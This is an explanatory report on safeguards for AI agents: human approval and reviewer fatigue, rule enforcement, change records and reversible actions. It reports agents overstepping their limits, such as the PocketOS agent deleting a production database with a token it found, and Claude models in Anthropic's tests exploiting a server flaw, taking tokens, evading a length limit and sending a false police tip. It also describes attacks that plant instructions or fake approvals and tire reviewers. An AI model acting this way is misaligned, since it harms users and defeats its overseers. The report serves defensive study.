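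*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Routine requests use up the attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one, so beyond some point each additional request makes the whole system less safe.

The paper supports this with a simulation that assumes a rate at which reviewers tire. Danger was lowest when about two thirds of the actions went to the reviewer. Most of the 125 simulated actions were difficult or hostile, so this high share is no guide to a real deployment, where most actions are routine. The argument still holds whenever reviewers' attention falls fast enough. In Anthropic's experiment, people's catch rate fell by more than two thirds over a session.

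Too many approval requests also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An organisation that relies on human approval should therefore find out how often its staff have switched it off.

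An attacker can exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Someone who plants instructions in the retailer's product reviews could make the assistant propose dozens of trivial refunds before the one the attacker wants. This attack would be harder if the system halted after a set number of approval requests per session.

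### What a person can add

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue for keeping people involved, although the evidence so far could suggest leaving them out altogether. They point out that an automatic check has to infer what the user wants from a request that is often vague. An instruction such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a better model would have to ask for it. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%.

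They also argue that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate the model that guards it. A person who sets a limit, such as access to a single folder, states their wishes directly, so software doesn't have to interpret them. This is a good argument for having people set the rules, but a weaker one for having them approve each action, since attackers can also deceive a tired reviewer.

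Their last argument is that the industry has already chosen human control. Of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions as the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This argument became weaker four months later, when Anthropic made an automatic check the default for many of its users, partly because manual approval had performed so badly. Companies may have chosen human review more because they lacked a good alternative than because it worked well.

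The argument from missing information is much stronger, and it is compatible with the tester study. The testers could contribute little beyond recognising dangerous commands, which the classifier did better. An engineer who asked the agent to cancel a job knows which job they meant, but the classifier often lacks that information. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined at launch were mistakes about what the user had consented to. The 6 in 116 figure therefore probably understates how much a system's owner could add, though nobody has measured the difference.

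This also explains why Anthropic recommends auto mode for most work but still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. These changes are rare enough for an engineer to give each one real attention, which is hard to do with the sixtieth prompt of an afternoon. The engineer may also know relevant facts, such as that a customer is running a critical job that evening.

People can also take responsibility. An engineer who approves a database change can explain the decision to colleagues and customers and correct mistakes, which a classifier cannot do. In some fields, the law requires human oversight. But if the reviewer has no fair chance of noticing an error, making them responsible gives the organisation someone to blame without reducing the risk.

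### Making fewer and larger decisions

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. A plan gives the reviewer enough context to judge whether the agent has understood the task, and the reviewer sees one plan instead of dozens of action requests.

However, the two rates measure different things. Most single actions are harmless, so users may be right to approve nearly all of them. Users can also reject a plan without noticing any danger, because they prefer another design or want an extra feature. The 39% rate shows that people engage with plans. To find out whether reviewing plans also helps them catch dangerous steps, somebody would have to repeat the tester study with a harmful step hidden in a plan.

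Plan review can also fail because the agent may depart from the plan. The server agent could present a sensible plan to move a database and then, when one step fails, delete the old copy to free up space. An automatic check can compare each later call with the approved plan and ask the person again only when a call differs from it. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the call and asked the user what to do next, so the user had only one decision to make and could see why it mattered.

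Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three permission designs. In one, users wrote rules in advance that allowed the agent to act, required it to ask, or forbade the action, depending on the kind of consequence. These rules led to fewer prompts about excessive actions, but they also stopped fewer of those actions than ordinary approval did. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

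Only 26 of the 140 rules settled a case in advance. The other 114 required the agent to ask, which only postponed the decision. Users might have done better to forbid some actions outright. In the study, a ban on actions involving private data would have stopped every excessive action of that kind without blocking anything the tasks required. No single rule worked for the other kinds of action, because each kind included both necessary and excessive actions.

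An organisation can use this to decide which actions a person should review. If a reviewer would always refuse an action, a fixed rule can block it. If a reviewer would nearly always approve it and a mistake would be easy to undo, the action can run and someone can check a sample later. The retailer could refuse refunds to accounts that didn't pay for the order, run small refunds automatically, and ask a supervisor only about large or unusual ones.

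### What the request should show

Many permission prompts give the reviewer too little information. In 31 of the 290 file-damage reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some commands were too complicated to read at a glance, while short ones such as "python3 setup.py" didn't show what the script would do.

A useful request would list what will change. If the server agent wants to delete old backups, the engineer should see which backups, how old they are, whether other copies exist and whether anyone can restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, also recommends making consequences and reversibility clearer. Safety Sentry partly does this by writing a reason for each verdict and a specific question when it asks. Generating them takes about 1.6 seconds per call, which is negligible compared with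 the time a person needs to answer.

The information should come from the relevant systems where possible, because a manipulated agent may describe a payment to an attacker as an ordinary refund. The retailer's software can fetch the original payment account from the order record, show it beside the proposed one and highlight any difference, so that the supervisor can check the refund without relying on the assistant's description.

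The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. For a few important decisions, the software could show the reviewer the facts and record their judgement before revealing the agent's proposal. A nurse in the clinic could read a patient's question and decide how urgent it is before seeing the assistant's draft. This takes longer, so it suits a dozen cases a day better than several hundred.

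Reviewers also need more choices than yes and no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a developer choose either simple confirmation or a step in which a person can change the action's details or add context. The second option would let the retailer's supervisor correct a refund from £400 to £40 without rejecting it and starting again. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If an engineer refuses to let the agent delete one server, the refusal should make clear whether the agent may try deleting another.

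### Time and authority to refuse

A reviewer who receives 500 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs more than four hours a day. If the organisation expects staff to review requests between other tasks, they will have to approve most of them unread. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people who use an agent must pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time, and that oversight often demands more than they can keep up with. Giving the most important decisions to someone whose job at that moment is to review may help, though none of the studies above tests this.

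The reviewer must also be free to refuse. A support supervisor whose manager measures tickets closed per hour has a reason to approve, and so does an engineer who expects complaints about every delayed release. The organisation can reduce this pressure by counting justified refusals as good work and by setting a safe default for requests that nobody answers in time. In most cases, the action shouldn't run by default. But where delay is dangerous, as when a patient describes symptoms of an overdose, the system needs a prepared response, such as emergency advice that clinicians have already approved.

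An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch dangerous actions by repeating Anthropic's method on a small scale. It can insert test requests that look dangerous but have no effect if approved, and count how often reviewers stop them. If reviewers miss most of the tests, the organisation should send them fewer requests or improve the information each request shows. The approval rate alone isn't enough to judge reviewers, because careless reviewers approve nearly everything, and so do careful reviewers when the actions are harmless.

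### Tying an approval to what the person reviewed

Even a careful approval offers little protection if the action changes afterwards. Suppose an engineer reads and approves a proposed change to a server's configuration, and the agent then edits one more line before applying it. The log will record the engineer's approval, though nobody approved the version that ran.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a way to prevent this. When a person decides, the software stores the decision in a record that nobody can alter later, together with the evidence on the reviewer's screen and a hash of the item. A hash is a short code computed from data, which changes if the data changes. A separate program then carries out the action, and it alone holds the password or key that the action requires. It acts only if four conditions hold:

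1. The agent's work actually passed through the approval step that the rules require for this action.
2. The reviewer decided under the version of the rules that was in force when this piece of work began.
3. The item about to take effect has the same hash as the one the reviewer approved. If the reviewer edited it, the hash must match the edited version.
4. If the system is reusing an earlier decision, the circumstances match, the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid, and the system has written a new record. If a fixed rule took the decision, its checks have passed.

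In the configuration example, the extra line would change the hash, so the third condition would fail and the changed version would go back for review.

The separate key is essential because an agent that can reach a key for changing the server directly can skip the approval step. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor can usually access the user's own credentials when they run commands. An organisation would first have to remove those credentials from the agent's environment, which may take more work than building the approval record.

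#### What happened when the system reused old decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on 271,035 records of past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. Where the records included the item itself, the software reproduced the item's hash every time. A separate checker correctly classified all 999 artificial workflow plans, some of which lacked a required approval step or had the wrong type of approval.

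They also simulated reusing a person's earlier decision when the same situation came up again, and compared the result with what people had actually decided the second time. The last column gives the approximate share of reused decisions that differed from the recorded ones:

| Type of decision | Records | Reviews avoided | Reused decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 4% |
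| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 38% |

Reuse was reliable only for code changes, where it almost never applied. For the other two, people often decided differently in situations the software had treated as the same. Many of these differences may be matters of taste, such as two editors smoothing the same sentence in different ways. They still cast doubt on the "don't ask again" button, which applies one approval to all similar cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

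Rules that skipped review altogether varied as much. Letting documentation-only changes through raised the share of code reviews avoided to 8.5%, and about 1% of the avoided reviews would have ended differently. A rule for short, apparently low-risk translations did far worse, since people had decided differently on about 63% of the translations it let through. Each record named the rule behind the decision, so the researchers could trace the problem to that rule, which an ordinary log of approvals might not have allowed.

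The tests have not shown that the design makes a working system safer. The researchers did not run it in a live deployment or compare it with existing approval tools, and the public records contained no proof of reviewers' authority. The design also cannot improve a reviewer's judgement. If an engineer approves a dangerous change without reading it, all four conditions can hold and the change will run as approved.

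## Why does system administration need its own rules?

An approval step can stop only the actions that pass through it. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. It did so without asking anyone, despite written instructions not to run destructive commands. The case helps explain why Verma and colleagues treat system administration separately and recommend domain-specific policies for it.

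### How an agent deleted the PocketOS database

The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

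To do this, the agent needed an API token, a key that a program presents to an online service in place of a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in the company's Railway account. The agent put the token into a single command with the volume's identifier, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers were using.

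The backups were on the same volume, and the newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and helped the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request had also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable, but Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster.

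Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume on its website, but this safeguard didn't cover requests from programs. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. Staff replied that deletions requested by programs were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying those deletions by 48 hours too, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May.

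Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab says PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make this obvious. Such a token might not have helped, because it limits where a program can act but not what it can do there. If Crane needed the token to manage the domains of live services, it would have had to cover the production environment, and could probably still have deleted a production volume.

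When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its instructions. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can plausibly explain almost anything it has done. The instructions did exist, but the one the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a volume at a cloud provider isn't a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of that instruction but not its wording.

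Several measures could have interrupted this sequence:

| What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent responded to a credential error by deleting storage | A rule that the agent must stop and report credential errors |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A separate account that can read only the files the task needs |
| The token allowed every operation | A token that can only change domains |
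| The agent sent the request from a general command line | A block on connections to the provider, except through approved tools |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A confirmation the agent cannot give itself, or a delay during which staff can undo the deletion |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Backups in a different account, out of the token's reach |

Only the first of these could depend on the agent's cooperation. A person asked to approve the command might not have stopped it, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The request would have looked like routine staging work unless the software had looked up that identifier and shown that it belonged to the live database.

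### RAIL Guard's results by field

In RAIL Guard's tool-call experiment, Verma and colleagues tested five fields, including system administration. Without a guard, 21.5% of system administration runs had unsafe executions, the same share as for runs involving files and databases. Evaluating actions before they ran and revising the plan cut the rate to zero for healthcare data and 10.5% for files and databases, but only to 16.5% for system administration. In finance, a guard that checked only the agent's text raised the rate from 4.5% to 6.5%.

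The design implies 320 runs per field, but 21.5% of 320 is 68.8, which is not a whole number. All the percentages fit 200 runs per field, which agrees with the earlier estimate that only 250 of the 400 scenarios counted. If there were 200 runs per field, unsafe executions in system administration fell from 43 to 33.

This difference is not statistically significant in an unpaired test, which treats the two conditions as separate samples (p is about 0.2). The results are compatible with anything from a reduction of 13 percentage points to an increase of 3. The fall from 43 to 21 for files and databases is much clearer (p is about 0.003). The same scenarios ran in both conditions, so a paired test, which compares them one by one, might detect a smaller effect.

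Unsafe executions in finance rose from 9 to 13, which may well be chance (p ≈ 0.4). Verma and colleagues suggest that checking text can interfere with legitimate financial calls, but that would increase false blocks, not unsafe executions.

It is also uncertain whether guards are less effective in system administration than in file work. With a guard, system administration had 33 unsafe executions and file work had 21, a difference with a p-value of about 0.08. The evidence that fields differ without a guard is much stronger. System administration and file work accounted for 86 of the 106 unsafe executions without a guard, and the other three fields accounted for 20. Even with the strictest guard, 33 of the remaining 71 were in system administration.

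These figures show that a general guard leaves a serious problem in system administration. Verma and colleagues did not test domain-specific rules, so the figures don't show whether such rules would solve it.

### What agents do when an instruction is incomplete

A command to restart a service may be right on one server and disastrous on another, and people who ask for such work often leave out important details. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to test how agents respond to such requests. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old code branches, silencing a known alert and rolling back a release. Each family draws on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a real tool.

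For each family, they wrote one complete instruction and then varied it in three ways:

- how clearly it stated the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identified the target, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" (four levels)
- whether it placed the action on a contained system or on a shared or production system (two levels)

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in all. The environment and correct action were the same in every version of a task. The agent worked in an isolated container with permission prompts turned off. A program then compared the system's state before and after each run and recorded whether the agent had done the intended thing, touched a wrong target, or gone further than necessary.

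The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and an open-source agent called OpenCode. Depending on the combination, the agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range as the share of all runs, but that share is 27.0–46.3% because the agents often did nothing.

An imprecise target did the most damage. The table gives the results for runs in which the agent acted:

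| Instruction | Correct and within scope | Wrong target | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named uniquely | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target described most vaguely | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

When the instruction named the target, the agents acted in 70.9% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, they still acted in 59.5%, usually by picking a plausible object from what they could see. Instructions that were unclear about the intended action did less harm, because an agent that knew the target could often work out what the user wanted.

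Signs that an action could cause widespread damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the container may have found nothing to confirm the danger. Even so, an organisation can't rely on the word "production" to make an agent careful.

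How often an agent asked for clarification depended on both the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38–45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in only 1.7%. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex but 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it.

The results also support treating live operations differently from other software work. Agents went too far in 14–38% of runs on tasks such as managing issues, branches and build files, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues explain that deleting a branch affects one object, while changing traffic routing or alert settings can affect every service that shares them. The infrastructure figure is less certain because the paper lists seven task families for that group in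 one place and three in another.

These rates don't predict how often a current agent would cause an incident. Most of the prompts were deliberately incomplete, the models included small ones such as Haiku 4.5, and nobody could approve or refuse an action. Ji and colleagues also didn't give the same instructions to human engineers, who sometimes guess too. But a missing target had such a large effect that it probably affects better models to some degree.

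### What a policy for operations contains

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents that help run networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or act without supervision. For each level of autonomy, they recommend specifying:

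- which tools the agent may use
- what evidence it must collect before acting
- which checks it cannot bypass
- how much it may do in one run
- how it must introduce and reverse changes
- what it must record

They also separate permission to propose a change from permission to make it. For example, an agent could draft a new firewall rule without being able to apply it.

The policy for the agent that maintains cloud servers should start with credentials. The agent needs its own account, with different keys for test and production. A test key doesn't work in production, so an agent using one can't harm production even if it mistakes which environment it is in. A separate account also lets staff distinguish the agent's actions from an engineer's in the logs. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving every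 agent its own account, with minimal permissions and a separate audit trail.

Separate accounts achieve little if an engineer's keys remain in files that the agent can read. Railway avoids this by offering a connection for agents in which the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. Railway then issues tokens that soon expire, so no usable key stays on the disk for an agent to find later.

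Permissions should limit which operations are allowed, in which environments and on which resources. A key for managing domains should not be able to delete storage, even in the right environment. Crane asked for such limits after the incident.

The policy should also require a named target. If an engineer asks the agent to remove "the old server", the software can refuse any deletion that lacks a unique identifier, look that identifier up in the company's inventory, and show the engineer what it belongs to. UnderSpecBench suggests that this would prevent many errors. But even with a uniquely named target, agents went too far in almost a third of the runs in which they acted, so the policy also needs to limit the extent of a change. It might allow the agent to restart one server at a time but not a whole group.

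A maintenance window is an agreed period for risky changes, usually when few customers are online and engineers are available to deal with problems. Outside it, the agent could still read logs and prepare a database upgrade, but it couldn't start the upgrade.

The policy also needs a list of high-risk tools, such as those that delete storage or backups, change access rights, or turn off logging. The UnderSpecBench results suggest adding tools that change shared settings, such as traffic routing and alerts, even when a request concerns only one service.

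Actions on the list should need approval from a second person, who did not give the agent the task and can judge the request independently. That person should approve through a channel the agent cannot use, because the step gives no protection if the agent can type the confirmation itself. How well the approver judges the request depends on the conditions described in "When does a person's approval make an action safer?".

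Classifying tools by risk works only if the tools are narrow. Many agents have a general tool that runs any command, whether it lists files or deletes a database. The PocketOS agent used such a tool. If a policy classifies the general tool as low-risk, the agent can do almost anything without approval. If the policy classifies it as high-risk, engineers will have to approve hundreds of harmless commands. It is better to give the agent specific tools for common jobs and keep the general one for cases that a person supervises.

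### Enforcing the rules outside the model

The PocketOS agent's rules were part of its instructions, so they worked only if the model followed them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that separate software enforces. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more checks, and an action to enforce if all the checks are true. The software can stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider, or run a predefined action instead.

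A rule for the cloud server agent could look like this, where an exclamation mark means "not":

```
rule @protect_live_storage
trigger delete_volume
check
  !is_listed_test_volume
  !matches_approved_change
enforce
  stop
end
```

When the agent tries to delete a volume, the software checks whether the volume is on a list of test volumes and whether an approved change covers the deletion. If neither is true, it stops the agent. The organisation has to write both checks as short programs.

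The first check treats every volume as live unless it is listed as non-production, so a gap in the list causes an unnecessary block instead of a lost database. If the check protected only volumes listed as production, the agent could delete any live volume that somebody had forgotten to list.

#### How well AgentSpec worked

Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught more than 90% of unsafe code. The table behind that figure lists 422 attempts by an agent to run code, of which the rules flagged 333. Another 58 attempts belonged to two categories where the code turned out not to contain the fault in question. Excluding those gives 333 of 364, or 91%. But when the researchers reviewed the flagged code, they judged about one case in six harmless and let it run.

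The researchers had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested them on. The rules in their experiment with simulated household robots had the same advantage. They stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, and the robot completed only slightly fewer safe tasks (54.3%, down from 58.6%). In the later robot tests described under pre-action evaluation, AgentSpec prevented only about a quarter of the harm. Rules can work very well against the dangers their writers had in mind but poorly against others.

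Writing such rules takes time, so Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, an older model, to write them. Its rules caught 87% of risky code in new test cases. For the robots, almost everything its rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. A model can therefore save time by drafting rules, but an engineer should look for what it left out.

#### Checking an action against change records

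Many IT departments keep records of approved changes. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that uses these records. In its scenarios, an agent helps run a computer network and reads tickets, logs and chat messages, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. The harder attacks include fake approvals, such as a note claiming that a manager has already authorised an urgent change.

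The guard ignores these texts. Before the agent changes a configuration, the guard consults the official record and allows the change only if six conditions hold:

1. The change has been approved.
2. The maintenance window is open.
3. The agent is using the approved tool.
4. The target is the approved device.
5. The new configuration is the approved one.
6. The record has a change number.

If any condition fails, the guard substitutes a harmless action such as fetching the logs. The researchers compared it with other defences in 240 attacks and, for some of them, 30 legitimate changes:

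| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Legitimate changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions to the model | 25.6% | 100% |
| Second model call judges the action | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on the configuration tool | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against change records | 0% | 100% |

The ban made the agent useless for approved work. An attacker could also still get the agent to reveal a map of the internal network, because that request only reads data and a policy that restricts only changes would miss it. The guard that used change records also restricted reading sensitive data.

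The zero in the table is to be expected if the guard worked as designed, because the attackers could not alter the approval records and none of their changes had approval. The guard also allowed all 30 legitimate changes, which is more informative. In a separate test, Shayoni and colleagues altered approval records in 90 ways, for example by naming the wrong device, and the guard blocked the change every time.

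The three models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably resist more of the attacks on their own. But the guard's decision doesn't depend on the model. It would also have blocked the deletion at PocketOS if the request had passed through it, because nobody had approved removing that volume.

The agent must not be able to edit the change records, or it could approve its own work. Engineers may overlook this if they want the same agent to open and update tickets. They can let it draft a request while reserving the approval field for people.

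### Where fixed rules fail

The example rule above would not have protected PocketOS by itself. It applies when the agent uses a tool called "delete_volume", but the PocketOS agent sent its request from a general command line. Agents in the independent test of Claude Code's auto mode also found routes that its rules didn't cover. The most reliable place for a rule is therefore the system that carries out the action. If Railway requires a second approval before it deletes a live volume, the rule applies whichever tool sends the request.

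Checks on the text of a command are easy to get around, even by accident. Wang and colleagues suggest searching code for a command that deletes files, but a program can delete files in many other ways.

Rules also depend on accurate records. If the inventory still lists a server as a test machine after customers have begun using it, a rule that lets the AI delete test machines will let it delete that server. Staff need to update the inventory as part of each change.

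Even with accurate records, a rule can't determine whether an approved action is still wise. An engineer may approve the removal of two spare servers on Monday, and a surge in traffic may make them essential before the maintenance window opens on Tuesday night. The removal would still meet all six conditions in NetInjectBench. A guard that uses a model could detect the surge, and so could an engineer who checks the system just before the change. This is a good reason to use rules alongside other checks.

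Rules can also block the right repair in an emergency. If a service fails at three in the morning, the repair may have no approved change record and fall outside every maintenance window. The organisation can prepare by approving some reversible repairs in advance, such as restarting a failed server, and by letting an on-call engineer grant temporary permission for others. Without such a procedure, staff will be tempted to give the agent broad, permanent permissions.

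A permitted action can still have unexpected side effects, some of which a trial run in an isolated copy of the system can reveal.

### Removing access altogether

When an organisation can't write reliable rules for an activity, it can remove the agent's access. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It had found that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases:

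- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's software, and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations.
- Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to obtain data that normally costs money.
- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had put on web addresses to block attacks.
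- Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

The second case resembles PocketOS because the model used a key it found while trying to complete a task. The last two show different weaknesses of fixed rules. In one, the models got around the limit, and in the other, nobody had written a rule for the action that caused trouble.

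Anthropic considered the practical harm minimal and had already introduced a classifier for some of these dangers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The company has also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the new tools blocked every known case in tests. The tests give little evidence about cases that nobody has found yet. Anthropic is keeping live access off until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and it has moved some evaluations offline and stopped others.

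These were evaluations, not work on customers' servers, and Anthropic could interrupt them more easily than a company could stop maintaining its systems. But an agent that maintains servers seldom needs access to the whole internet, so the organisation can block all outside connections by default and allow only those that particular jobs require, such as downloads from an approved software source. In the PocketOS case, such a block would have stopped the deletion request from reaching Railway, even with a valid token.

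## Can an action be tried out or undone before it does lasting harm?

Every check lets some dangerous actions through, and the harm they do depends on whether someone can reverse them. If the retailer's assistant garbles a product description, staff can restore the old text in seconds, so a quick check of each edit is enough. But nobody can take back a customer's address once the assistant has emailed it to a stranger, so prevention is the only real protection. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for agent security, therefore gives advance checks more weight when an action affects outside systems, and calls for human approval if the action is irreversible.

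Waghmare and Sufi turn this principle into five classes, each with a default rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | What it takes to put the action right | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
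| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone |

The classes in the table are hard to assign. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings matched those already in the registry, and 67 were stricter. The right class can also depend on the software. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by typing text into a web form, closing the tab and then restoring it. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered it from a rich-text editor. An organisation should therefore test whether it can undo an action in its own setup before letting an agent take that action unchecked.

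### Four ways to keep an action reversible

Engineers can try an action in a copy of the system, delay its commit (the point at which changes become permanent or visible to others), make deletions temporary, or restore a backup. These methods differ in how far the action has gone by the time anyone can judge its result:

| Method | What happens to the live system | Last chance to stop or reverse the action |
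|---|---|---|
| Trial run in a copy | Nothing, while the action runs on a duplicate | After the effects appear in the copy |
| Delayed commit | Nothing, while changes and messages wait | Until a person or program releases them |
| Soft delete | The item goes out of use, but the system keeps it | Until the retention period ends |
| Restore from backup | The action takes full effect | As long as a usable backup exists |

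The first two can prevent harm, while the others can only reduce how long it lasts. A soft delete also protects against only the operations it covers, as PocketOS found when its agent bypassed the soft delete on Railway's website.

Delayed commit is useful when the danger comes from a combination of steps. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give the example of an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarising them and writing to the on-call team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Their system, Cordon, keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks what information each message came from before it releases anything. Cordon stopped the violation in all 45 risky workflows they tested, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. Cordon was designed for these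 kinds of failure, so it might do worse against others.

### How Caper tries out a command

The text of a shell command often reveals little about its effects. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". What "clean" does depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. It might delete only the build folder, which "make" then recreates, or it might delete the source code and its entire version history. A guard that checks only the command's text can't distinguish these cases.

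Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, the system presented in *Shall We Approve?*, to judge the effects instead. It handles each shell command in five steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in the container without network access. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and holds back the output.
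3. It reduces this record to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reads of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report shows what changed in the text.
4. A language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's task and the conversation so far.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

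An allowed command runs only once, because the trial becomes the real run. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record. In one test, a script that supposedly checked the project's dependencies read a credentials file and tried to contact three outside addresses. The connections failed because the container had no network, but the report showed the attempts and the approver blocked the command.

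Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds. The same model took 3.3 seconds without a report, so nearly all the delay comes from using a large model as approver. The work on the container adds about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

### How much harm Caper prevented

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), places agents in 716 realistic software projects, each with a hidden hazard. In 289 tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in a file or a tool's output. In 186, the agent can meet an ordinary request safely or by a dangerous shortcut. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a note in a README file, shows that the request itself would be dangerous there. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested, but it still caused harm in 54.7% of its runs, excluding those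 where it failed to act or refused needlessly.

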